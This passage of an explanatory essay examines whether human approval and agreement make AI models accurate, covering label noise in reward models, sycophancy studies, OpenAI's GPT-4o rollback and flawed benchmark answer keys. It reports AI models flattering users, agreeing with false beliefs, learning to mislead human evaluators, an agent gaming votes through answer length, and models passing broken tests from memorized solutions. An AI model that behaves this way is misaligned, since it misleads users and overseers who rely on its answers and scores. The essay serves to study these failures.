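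Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges. Each judge compared two replies and gave its reasons, and Wu's next message misstated which one it had preferred. Nine judges accepted the misstatement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Wu then repeated the test with judges that had given a choice without reasons. Four models did significantly worse, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six still caught nearly every misstatement. The paper's summary describes detection as "shallow text matching", which seems fair for those four models but too harsh for the others.

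Disagreement worked much better than deception. When Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but argued for the other reply and asked it to reconsider, the typical judge switched 91% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the test for two others.

The third experiment tested whether a developer would notice bad labels. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on unaltered labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, reversing 20% lowered it by 2.5 points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. At 50%, where the labels are pure noise, accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

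Accuracy holds up because random reversals shrink the gaps between scores but usually don't change which answer is ahead. In the earlier arithmetic example, nine out of ten annotators preferred "four" to "five", which put "four" 2.2 points ahead. If someone reverses 30% of those labels at random, "four" still wins 66% of the comparisons and leads by about 0.7 points. This is the favorable case of Condorcet's theorem, in which independent mistakes cancel out when there are enough labels.

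The shrinking gaps matter. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the average gap. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. A reward model trained on the original labels scored these picks lower as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption it scored them no higher than random picks. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

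Random reversals also do less damage than reversals concentrated on close pairs. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the reward models lost nearly all of their signal. Wu argues that people are most likely to be unsure about these pairs. The study demonstrates that a developer could miss corrupted labels, but it doesn't show that annotators actually mislabel 10% or 30% of real items.

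If the crowdworkers who produced both sets of labels share a mistake, such as trusting confident answers too much, even an untouched test set can't reveal it.

### Are experts any better?

Medicine is a good place to test Condorcet's theorem on experts. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, analysed 40,762 diagnoses that physicians made for 2,133 written cases. Each physician could list several possible diagnoses, and a computer program combined the lists. Larger groups were more accurate, and each extra physician improved accuracy less than the one before, as the theorem predicts.

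On average, an individual physician's list left out the correct diagnosis 49% of the time. A group of such physicians can still identify it, because Condorcet's requirement that each voter be right more than half the time applies only to questions with two answers. When there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, the wrong votes are split among many of them, and the correct one may need only 30% of the votes to come first.

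The variety of reviewers mattered as well as their number. Adding one of the two best language models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The models were mostly better than the average physician, but they also made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time. The models were from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4, so current ones may make fewer mistakes that physicians can correct.

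The case writers supplied the correct diagnoses, and a panel of experts checked them. The standard therefore still depended on medical opinion, though not on that of the physicians who took part.

Specialists can share blind spots. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* covers 40 cases that intermediate and senior physicians diagnosed before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. At first, most of the senior physicians were right on 23 cases, and most of the intermediate physicians were right on 16. Both groups and the model failed on four. With the model's help, most of the senior physicians were right on 33 cases, but everyone still failed on three.

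Experts do worse when they are asked to approve a draft. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply that contained an error.

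If about 30% of physicians catch a given error, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single physician is. A majority of five would catch it 16% of the time, and a majority of eleven 8%. If a hospital instead stopped a reply whenever any of the five objected, it would catch the error 83% of the time, assuming the physicians erred independently, but it would also stop more good replies. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, because they would all be reading the same persuasive draft. *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* cites earlier research on mammograms in which an AI system's wrong recommendations swayed experienced readers as well as beginners.

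The study was a simulation with only twenty physicians and four faulty drafts, and there is evidence on the other side. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But someone correcting a dictated note can often compare it with a recording or with what they remember saying, while a physician checking advice to a patient may have to work out the right advice first. *For the record* also warns that omissions are hard to spot, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

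### What would make agreement more trustworthy?

Condorcet's theorem takes the reviewers as given. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the American philosopher Helen Longino asked how a scientific community should be organised for its agreement to deserve trust.

Longino argues that evidence supports a conclusion only with the help of background assumptions. In one of her examples, researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution saw early humans' chipped stones as hunting tools, while others who emphasised women's gathering saw them as tools for preparing plants. People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, so a community needs critics who don't share it. This is the same problem as the faulty dosage chart, and Longino sets four conditions for dealing with it.

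The first requirement is *open venues for criticism*. Annotators seldom have anywhere to say that an instruction is wrong. OpenAI's chat room for its InstructGPT contractors was a partial exception, since it was closed to anyone outside the project.

*Uptake* means that the community responds to criticism and sometimes changes its mind. A platform that pays only for labels matching the majority does the opposite, because it pushes critics to change their labels without revising the instructions.

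Of Longino's conditions, annotation projects come closest to meeting *shared standards*, since nearly all have written instructions. But Longino wants standards that members can appeal to when they criticise each other and that are open to criticism themselves, so instructions that annotators can only obey don't meet the condition.

The last condition is *equality of intellectual authority*, which Longino later called "tempered" equality. The views of someone who knows more can deserve more weight, but nobody's view should win because of their wealth or position. This condition is the hardest for an annotation platform to meet, because the people who write the instructions also pay the annotators. Annotators may have equal votes among themselves, but the client can overrule them or drop them for disagreeing. A pharmacist hired as an annotator might know that the dosage chart is wrong and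 still be marked down for saying so.

Longino doesn't claim that meeting all four conditions guarantees the truth, and labeling a photograph of a bird hardly requires a scientific community. Her conditions also seem to conflict with Condorcet's, because she calls for criticism, which is a form of influence, and he needs reviewers who don't influence each other. In a discussion among eleven reviewers, one confident speaker can sway the other ten, leaving only one independent opinion.

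A developer can get some of both by having the reviewers vote, discuss the items and vote again, and by keeping both sets of votes. To catch the errors from the faulty dosage chart, though, the reviewers would need to discuss some of the items they all agreed on, rather than the disputed ones, and at least one of them would need to have seen a better chart.

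## Does training on human approval make models more accurate?

Training on human approval can make a model more accurate even though reviewers miss mistakes, as long as they favour true answers over false ones often enough. InstructGPT was an early large test of this, and OpenAI reported clear gains in accuracy.

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness in two ways. One was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The other used tasks with a supplied text, such as summarising an article, where the answer should contain only information from that text. GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%.

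The paper's detailed results are less impressive. The TruthfulQA gains were "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Yet annotators preferred the small InstructGPT model's answers to those of the largest GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from approval, because InstructGPT learned to imitate contractors' answers before the reinforcement learning began. In the explainer *RLHF* (2023), the engineer Chip Huyen points out that, in the paper's results, the model trained only to imitate made things up less often than the one that also went through reinforcement learning. Annotators still preferred the reinforcement-learning model overall. So imitating the contractors' answers seems to have reduced invented content, and training on approval seems to have reversed part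 of that reduction.

Even with pre-training data mixed back in, InstructGPT trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

### Why approval and accuracy come apart

A reward model learns whatever predicts approval. If annotators tend to like answers that are correct and answers that sound confident, both qualities raise the score. A language model can therefore score higher by sounding confident, even on questions it can't answer correctly.

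Suppose being correct adds one point to an answer's score and sounding confident adds half a point. On a question the model can't answer correctly, it can still earn the half point, so training teaches it to give wrong answers confidently. The model can just as easily write longer answers or agree with the user if those also raise the score.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true, and argues that RLHF creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". For example, a chatbot with no access to shipping records might tell a customer to expect a parcel in three to five days. A reviewer who also can't see the records has no way to tell that the answer is invented.

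This describes the parcel well but is too strong as a general claim. When reviewers can recognise a false answer, truth affects the score, which is why "four" beats "five". DeVilling also says that reviewers penalise answers that admit uncertainty. But OpenAI told its annotators to reward such answers, and InstructGPT ended up hedging in its answer to a question about a cannonball and a pumpkin.

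### Telling users what they want to hear

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

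"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human labels encourage models to agree with users. The study took about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, used GPT-4 to describe how each pair of replies differed, and checked which differences predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. The labels also favoured truthful replies, so the two preferences conflicted whenever the user was wrong.

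Another experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a correction with no explanation isn't very helpful. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false reply higher about 45% of the time. Human reviewers also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

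### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A small bias in the labels can produce a large bias in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens, and the effect follows from the formula in the first section, new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β).

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it 20% of the time before reinforcement learning. If annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the reward model scores it about 0.4 points higher. After training, the model agrees 27% of the time if β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original model, is 1, and 94% of the time if β is 0.1. Real training only approximates this calculation, but low values of β are normal, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02.

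The same training reduces accuracy much less in a model that already gives the right answer almost every time. If the model had agreed only 0.1% of the time to begin with, training at 0.1 would raise that to about 5%.

When a model has many possible answers, gentle training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose agreement wins nine comparisons with 55% of the votes in each, and loses a tenth with only 5%. The nine wins add 0.2 points each, or 1.8 in total, while the loss subtracts 2.9, so the average favours correction. A few agreeing answers that reviewers find terrible can therefore keep gentle training from increasing sycophancy. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring agreeing answers, so it can increase sycophancy even when gentle training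 would reduce it.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion, and had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest as the number of answers grew.

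The same kind of reward model therefore made answers more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority of them. The answers came from a model instructed to agree or disagree, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a reviewer might reward agreement because the agreeable answer seems kinder or because the reviewer shares the user's false belief. If the second reason is important, labels should be worst when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer. They present this as a conjecture and didn't test it. If it is correct, thumbs-up ratings from chatbot users would be riskier to train on than ratings from hired annotators who read strangers' questions.

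### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

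OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

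This account is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and the company made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI also did not report how many more false statements the model made. The account does show that OpenAI's measures of approval did not detect a fault that a few experienced testers had noticed.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

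Approval can also rise because wrong answers get harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, and had the correct results for both. They then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was right.

After RLHF, people approved more of the models' outputs, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some answers about the passages now used selective or invented evidence. Some programs were harder to read, and passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try but failed the full set.

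The finding is weaker than it first looked. In a 2025 post-mortem on LessWrong, researchers who reviewed the code reported bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they no longer found the effect. They didn't dispute that training on approval can reward models for misleading people, and the reasoning behind that claim doesn't depend on this experiment. But the 24- and 18-point figures are a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does.

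### Ten models and their voters

The newest large experiment, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), follows models through a round of real user feedback. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea of AI systems building better AI systems.) It assigned ten AI agents to turn the same NVIDIA base model into a chatbot. Each agent ran on a different frontier model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and had six days to choose its own data and training methods.

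Visitors to a language-model conference in San Francisco, and others online, then asked questions and voted for one of two anonymous answers. Removing careless votes left 1,291. The ratings used 795 of these and excluded the rest, which came from conversations with web search.

They also ran 20 benchmarks. For 12 of them, they calculated how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own chatbot version, each model had closed. Across the ten models, this progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so people at this stage tended to prefer the more capable models.

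Voters also preferred longer answers, choosing the longer of two in 72% of the votes that had a winner. The researchers therefore calculated style-adjusted ratings by estimating how much length, lists, headings and bold text affect votes and removing that effect.

In the second stage, each agent received 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model, along with the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. A second arena produced 1,319 accepted votes, of which 1,096 counted towards the ratings. NVIDIA Instruct took part in both arenas, so the researchers could measure how each model's rating changed relative to it. By the style-adjusted ratings, eight of the ten models improved, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. A gain of that size raises a model's share of votes against a previously equal rival from 50% to 54%.

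The median gain in benchmark progress was only two points out of 100. Changes in ratings and changes in benchmark progress had a correlation of −0.19, so the models that people came to like more weren't noticeably the ones that had become more capable.

| Agent that trained the model | Rating change | Typical answer length (tokens) | Factual reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | 61 → 508 | −66.2 → −64.0 |
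| Step 5 Preview | +98 | 326 → 322 | −66.5 → −65.7 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | 342 → 460 | −61.5 → −57.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | +60 | 269 → 375 | −60.5 → −61.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45 | 358 → 382 | −65.7 → −65.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | +10 | 454 → 401 | −64.8 → −63.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | +9 | 523 → 414 | −53.5 → −63.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | 519 → 305 | −63.7 → −62.2 |
| Kimi K3 | −13 | 394 → 468 | −45.2 → −49.2 |
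| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −14 | 335 → 322 | −65.0 → −67.0 |

One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and pushed its model towards longer answers. The model with the largest gain had started with very short answers, and its new ones were eight times as long. Length can't explain every gain, since the Step-trained model gained 98 points with no change in length. Some of the longer answers were presumably better too, because a 61-token answer often leaves out something the user needed.

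The experiment can't show that the votes caused the gains, because every agent also had three extra days of training and no model went through those days without feedback. The MiniMax agent reported that it didn't train on its votes, yet its model still had the third-largest gain.

The eight-of-ten result is also less certain than it seems. Three of the eight gained ten points or fewer, but the margin of error on a typical rating is about 40 points either way. NVIDIA Instruct's first rating was uncertain by about 100 points either way, and an error in that rating would shift all ten comparisons together.

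The correlation of −0.19 is just as uncertain. With ten models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.65, positive or negative, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.5.

The 12 benchmarks don't measure only accuracy either. They include competition mathematics, programming, instruction following and conversations scored by an AI judge. Some failures were caused by formatting. The MiniMax-trained model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 48 to 5, mostly because 1,435 of its 1,584 answers didn't end with the line the scoring program requires.

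AA-Omniscience, a set of 600 questions that penalises wrong answers, is a better measure of factual accuracy. Its scores are in the last column of the table, but it isn't among the 12. Five models improved on it and five got worse. The correlation between changes in this score and changes in rating, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.6, which is close to the threshold for statistical significance and opposite in sign to −0.19. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single benchmark picked out afterwards and changes of a point or two could be noise. But it is still a reason not to cite *RSI Arena* as proof that approval and accuracy are unrelated.

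The scores themselves are less encouraging than the changes. NVIDIA Instruct had the highest rating before style adjustment in both rounds and the worst factual reliability score of all, at −72.5. The Kimi-trained model had the best factual score of the ten in the second round and the lowest style-adjusted rating.

### Can better feedback close the gap?

Defenders of human feedback can argue that most of these experiments used poor feedback, such as votes from visitors who had just read two answers, rather than judgements by trained reviewers with clear instructions and time to check.

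The instructions given to annotators seem to matter. OpenAI's annotators put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they labelled InstructGPT's training data, so its modest gains in truthfulness may understate how much training on approval can help. The excessive hedging also suggests that a line in the instructions can change how a model talks about uncertainty, and shows that an instruction can easily have too strong an effect. In another example from Ouyang and colleagues, someone asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and InstructGPT offers several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises, and suggest deliberately collecting more.

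The evidence for using expert reviewers is mixed. Expert testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o when ordinary users didn't, but the physicians described in the last section approved many faulty drafts. Expertise helps most when reviewers work out the answer before reading the model's version, but few annotation projects pay for the time this takes.

Scoring facts separately from human approval has the best evidence behind it. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ranked a model's answers by automatic estimates of how many of their claims were true, then trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones, without needing a human reviewer to approve any of them. Their model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in medical answers than a Llama 2 chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF.

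Shapira and colleagues propose keeping human approval as the reward but subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops reinforcement learning from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. They haven't trained a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model was used to pick the best of several answers. The penalty requires someone who knows that the user's belief is false and a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be as subtle as a choice of emphasis.

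*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers doesn't record whether the reviewer found the chosen one more accurate or just more agreeable. This is true of collecting more labels of the same kind, which would only measure the same bias more precisely. Reviewers could instead judge separately whether each answer is true and which one they prefer. That would at least record the difference, although Hosking and colleagues found that reviewers who dislike an answer also tend to find more factual errors in it.

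The GPT-6 Astra agent in *RSI Arena* used 170 of its comparisons to look for faults and wrote 76 corrected answers for its model to learn from, rather than training it to imitate the answers that won votes. The model's benchmark progress rose from 76% to 87%, the largest improvement of the ten, and its answers became much shorter without its ratings falling. Most of the benchmark gain came from following instructions better, and this was a single run by what may simply have been the strongest agent. Still, the agent treated a lost vote as a reason to check the answer, which relies less on the voter's judgement than treating the winner as correct.

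### Which questions has approval helped with?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after training on human feedback. Before this training, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and afterward it did much better. Its average score on a set of multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before the training and 74.0% after.

The difference makes sense if training on approval mainly changes which of its learned answers a model gives. Pre-training data usually includes both the popular myths that TruthfulQA tests and their corrections, so reviewers who know the corrections can train the model to give correct answers instead of popular ones. But if a model hasn't learned what it needs to answer an exam question, a reviewer's approval can't supply that knowledge.

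Training on human approval has also worked where reviewers can check an answer on the spot, as with a summary shown next to its article. Even there, written examples may have contributed more than the rankings. It has worked worst where checking an answer takes longer than reading it, as with a long program, and where the user has already stated a plausible wrong answer.

Feedback training made GPT-4's probabilities for exam answers much less reliable, a change that neither test measures. Before the training, the probabilities were well calibrated, so answers it gave an 80% chance of being right were right about 80% of the time.

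## Can tests, proofs and answer keys replace human agreement?

A developer can stop rewarding flattery and a confident tone by taking human approval out of the scoring. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program scores each attempt, for example giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The program needs an *answer key*, the reference answers or tests that determine which answers count as right.

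Counting letters suits training on automatically checked rewards, because a program can easily check the count. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained largely on such rewards, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

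The method has its own weaknesses. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model has no successful attempt to learn from. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful solution. And if the answer key is wrong, the reward pushes the model towards the wrong answer. People write the keys, so it matters how much each check depends on people.

### Software tests

SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from real open-source projects. The model gets a user's description of a problem and the code from before the fix. It writes a change without seeing the tests. A computer then runs tests that should pass only if the problem is gone, and others that check that nothing else has broken.

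Whether code passes its tests doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. But programmers usually wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and other correct fixes may fail them.

In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second check, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, despite the earlier review.

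In one task, a user requests that a program for drawing diagrams of code include some information it leaves out. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a good fix that uses any other name fails. In another task, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three.

You can show that the first test is faulty by writing a working fix under another name and running the test on it. Other cases are less clear because a good programmer might be expected to guess a missing requirement from the surrounding code, so the engineers had to judge what was reasonable. They had better evidence than most annotators because they could read the code and the tests, but their agreement still settled the question.

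The 59.4% overstates the problem in the benchmark as a whole, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the 138 tasks audited, or 16% of all 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Looking only at failures also makes it easier to find tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since its models look better if the tasks they fail are broken.

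Models could sometimes pass the faulty tests because they had memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software involved. A model trained on the answer can pass such a task when a model that writes a sound fix from scratch would fail.

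OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher then made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks to be broken. Separately, five engineers judged each flagged task before they looked at the automatic analysis, and the company escalated disagreements for further review. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks. Much of the difference came from tests that checked too little, which the engineers noticed more often.

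A faulty answer key can raise a score as well as lower it. The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3% (about 587 tasks). If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105.

Outsiders had also found problems. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, but the benchmark's maintainers did not reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' recorded history. The LessWrong figure is lower than OpenAI's partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

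### Formal proofs

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. If the proof passes, then, barring a bug in Lean, the statement follows from the axioms whether or not mathematicians agree. But people or AI models first have to translate the original question into Lean, and Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful to the original.

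Suppose somebody wants to state in Lean that n − 1 is always less than n. Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0, and the formal statement is false when n is 0. A model could disprove it and Lean would accept the disproof, even though the original claim about ordinary subtraction is true.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that depends on translating mathematical problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asks models to prove or disprove 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A Google project had already translated 50 of them, and Epoch used AI to translate the other 18. Epoch says its staff aren't Lean experts, these 18 may contain errors, and it is looking for more expert reviewers. In the first run,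 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved one problem and disproved another, while four other models solved none. A disproof is a good reason to re-read the formal statement, since a translation error can turn a true conjecture into a false one.

In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish that such work is correct without expert review. First Proof used expert review for a second batch of problems. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, two or three referees reviewed each question and gave the AI systems' answers one of four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected. For the middle grades, they also recorded whether the fault was a mathematical mistake or a missing citation.

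In August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, this time with formal proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that a model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript runs to 249 pages and that the Lean files never use "sorry", which marks a step left unproved.

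Somebody still has to check that the theorems Lean verified are the ones OpenAI announced. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a company blog, counts twelve formal statements that a reader would have to compare with the claims. In August their listed review status was "agent-reviewed", which isn't the same as a mathematician confirming that they match the claims. But comparing twelve statements is much less work than refereeing 249 pages, and the mathematician can rely on Lean to check the steps of the proofs.

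Formalising a proof can take a great deal of work. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model's solution took 18 pages, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that the 18-page version could cite but nobody had yet formalised.

Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, and passing Lean's checks doesn't guarantee that they can. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how the company Axiom pairs each formal proof with one that people can read. For a similar benchmark of open problems, Epoch AI records a solution when the checking program accepts it, but adds it to the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026).

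### What happened when Epoch checked its key?

Most mathematics benchmarks don't require a formal proof. In the original FrontierMath, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or a formula, and Epoch compares that answer with the key. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. According to a summary on systems-analysis.ru, an early re-check of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions.

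The number of faults turned out to be much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it released corrected scores. It didn't explain in the notice how reviewers would settle disagreements about a problem.

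The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that every model's score rose after the corrections, while the rankings stayed similar. The old benchmark was therefore better at comparing models than at showing how much mathematics they could do.

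Experts had approved these flawed problems, so their agreement was a poor guarantee of correctness. A correct derivation can show that the answer in the key is wrong, however many people approved it. Reviewers still have to read and accept the derivation, but any other competent mathematician can check it too. Missing assumptions are harder to resolve because someone has to decide what the writer of the problem meant.

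People also decide who gets to see an answer key. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. OpenAI's access doesn't make any answer less correct, but it would give the company an advantage over others whose models take the test if it used the solutions.

### Measurements

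Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction rather than an objective truth, because the people who turn measurements into a dataset choose the instrument, where to point it, how often to use it and which categories to record.

In their best example, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 kinds of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. After they regrouped the same pixels into five broader classes, a new model reached 92%.

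The higher score doesn't show that the second model was better at recognizing Martian terrain. If the longer list separates smooth bedrock from rough bedrock and the shorter one just has "bedrock", confusing the two no longer counts as a mistake. Blind guessing would also be right more often with fewer classes, 20% of the time with five equally common classes compared with 7% with 14. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can call either set of labels the right one without knowing what it is for. The difference between smooth and rough bedrock may matter for choosing a landing site but not for drawing a simple map.

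But the two sets of labels needn't contradict each other. The same patch of ground can be both "bedrock" and "rough bedrock", because the first category includes the second.

The mushroom dataset they discuss is a more serious problem. Its labels come from an American field guide, and there are only two, "edible" and "poisonous". Whoever built it recorded mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. This is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but it turns "we don't know" into a claim that the mushroom is poisonous, and some of those mushrooms may be harmless. The dataset doesn't record which ones were unknown, so later users can't correct for this. A third label, "unknown", would have been truer to the guide and made fewer unsupported claims.

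So one ground truth can be truer than another, even though people construct them all. Högberg and colleagues don't quite deny this, and their own examples suggest it. They ask whether the mushroom choice introduced errors. They also describe a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars, which counted a crater as fresh only if an earlier image showed the same spot without it. They say some "genuinely fresh" craters were probably mislabelled because no earlier image existed. A label can be wrong in this way only if the crater's age doesn't depend on the catalogue.

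Doctors disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings, so experts are not neutral sensors. That is a good reason to distrust a label on a scan, but whether the patient has a tumour doesn't depend on what the doctors think.

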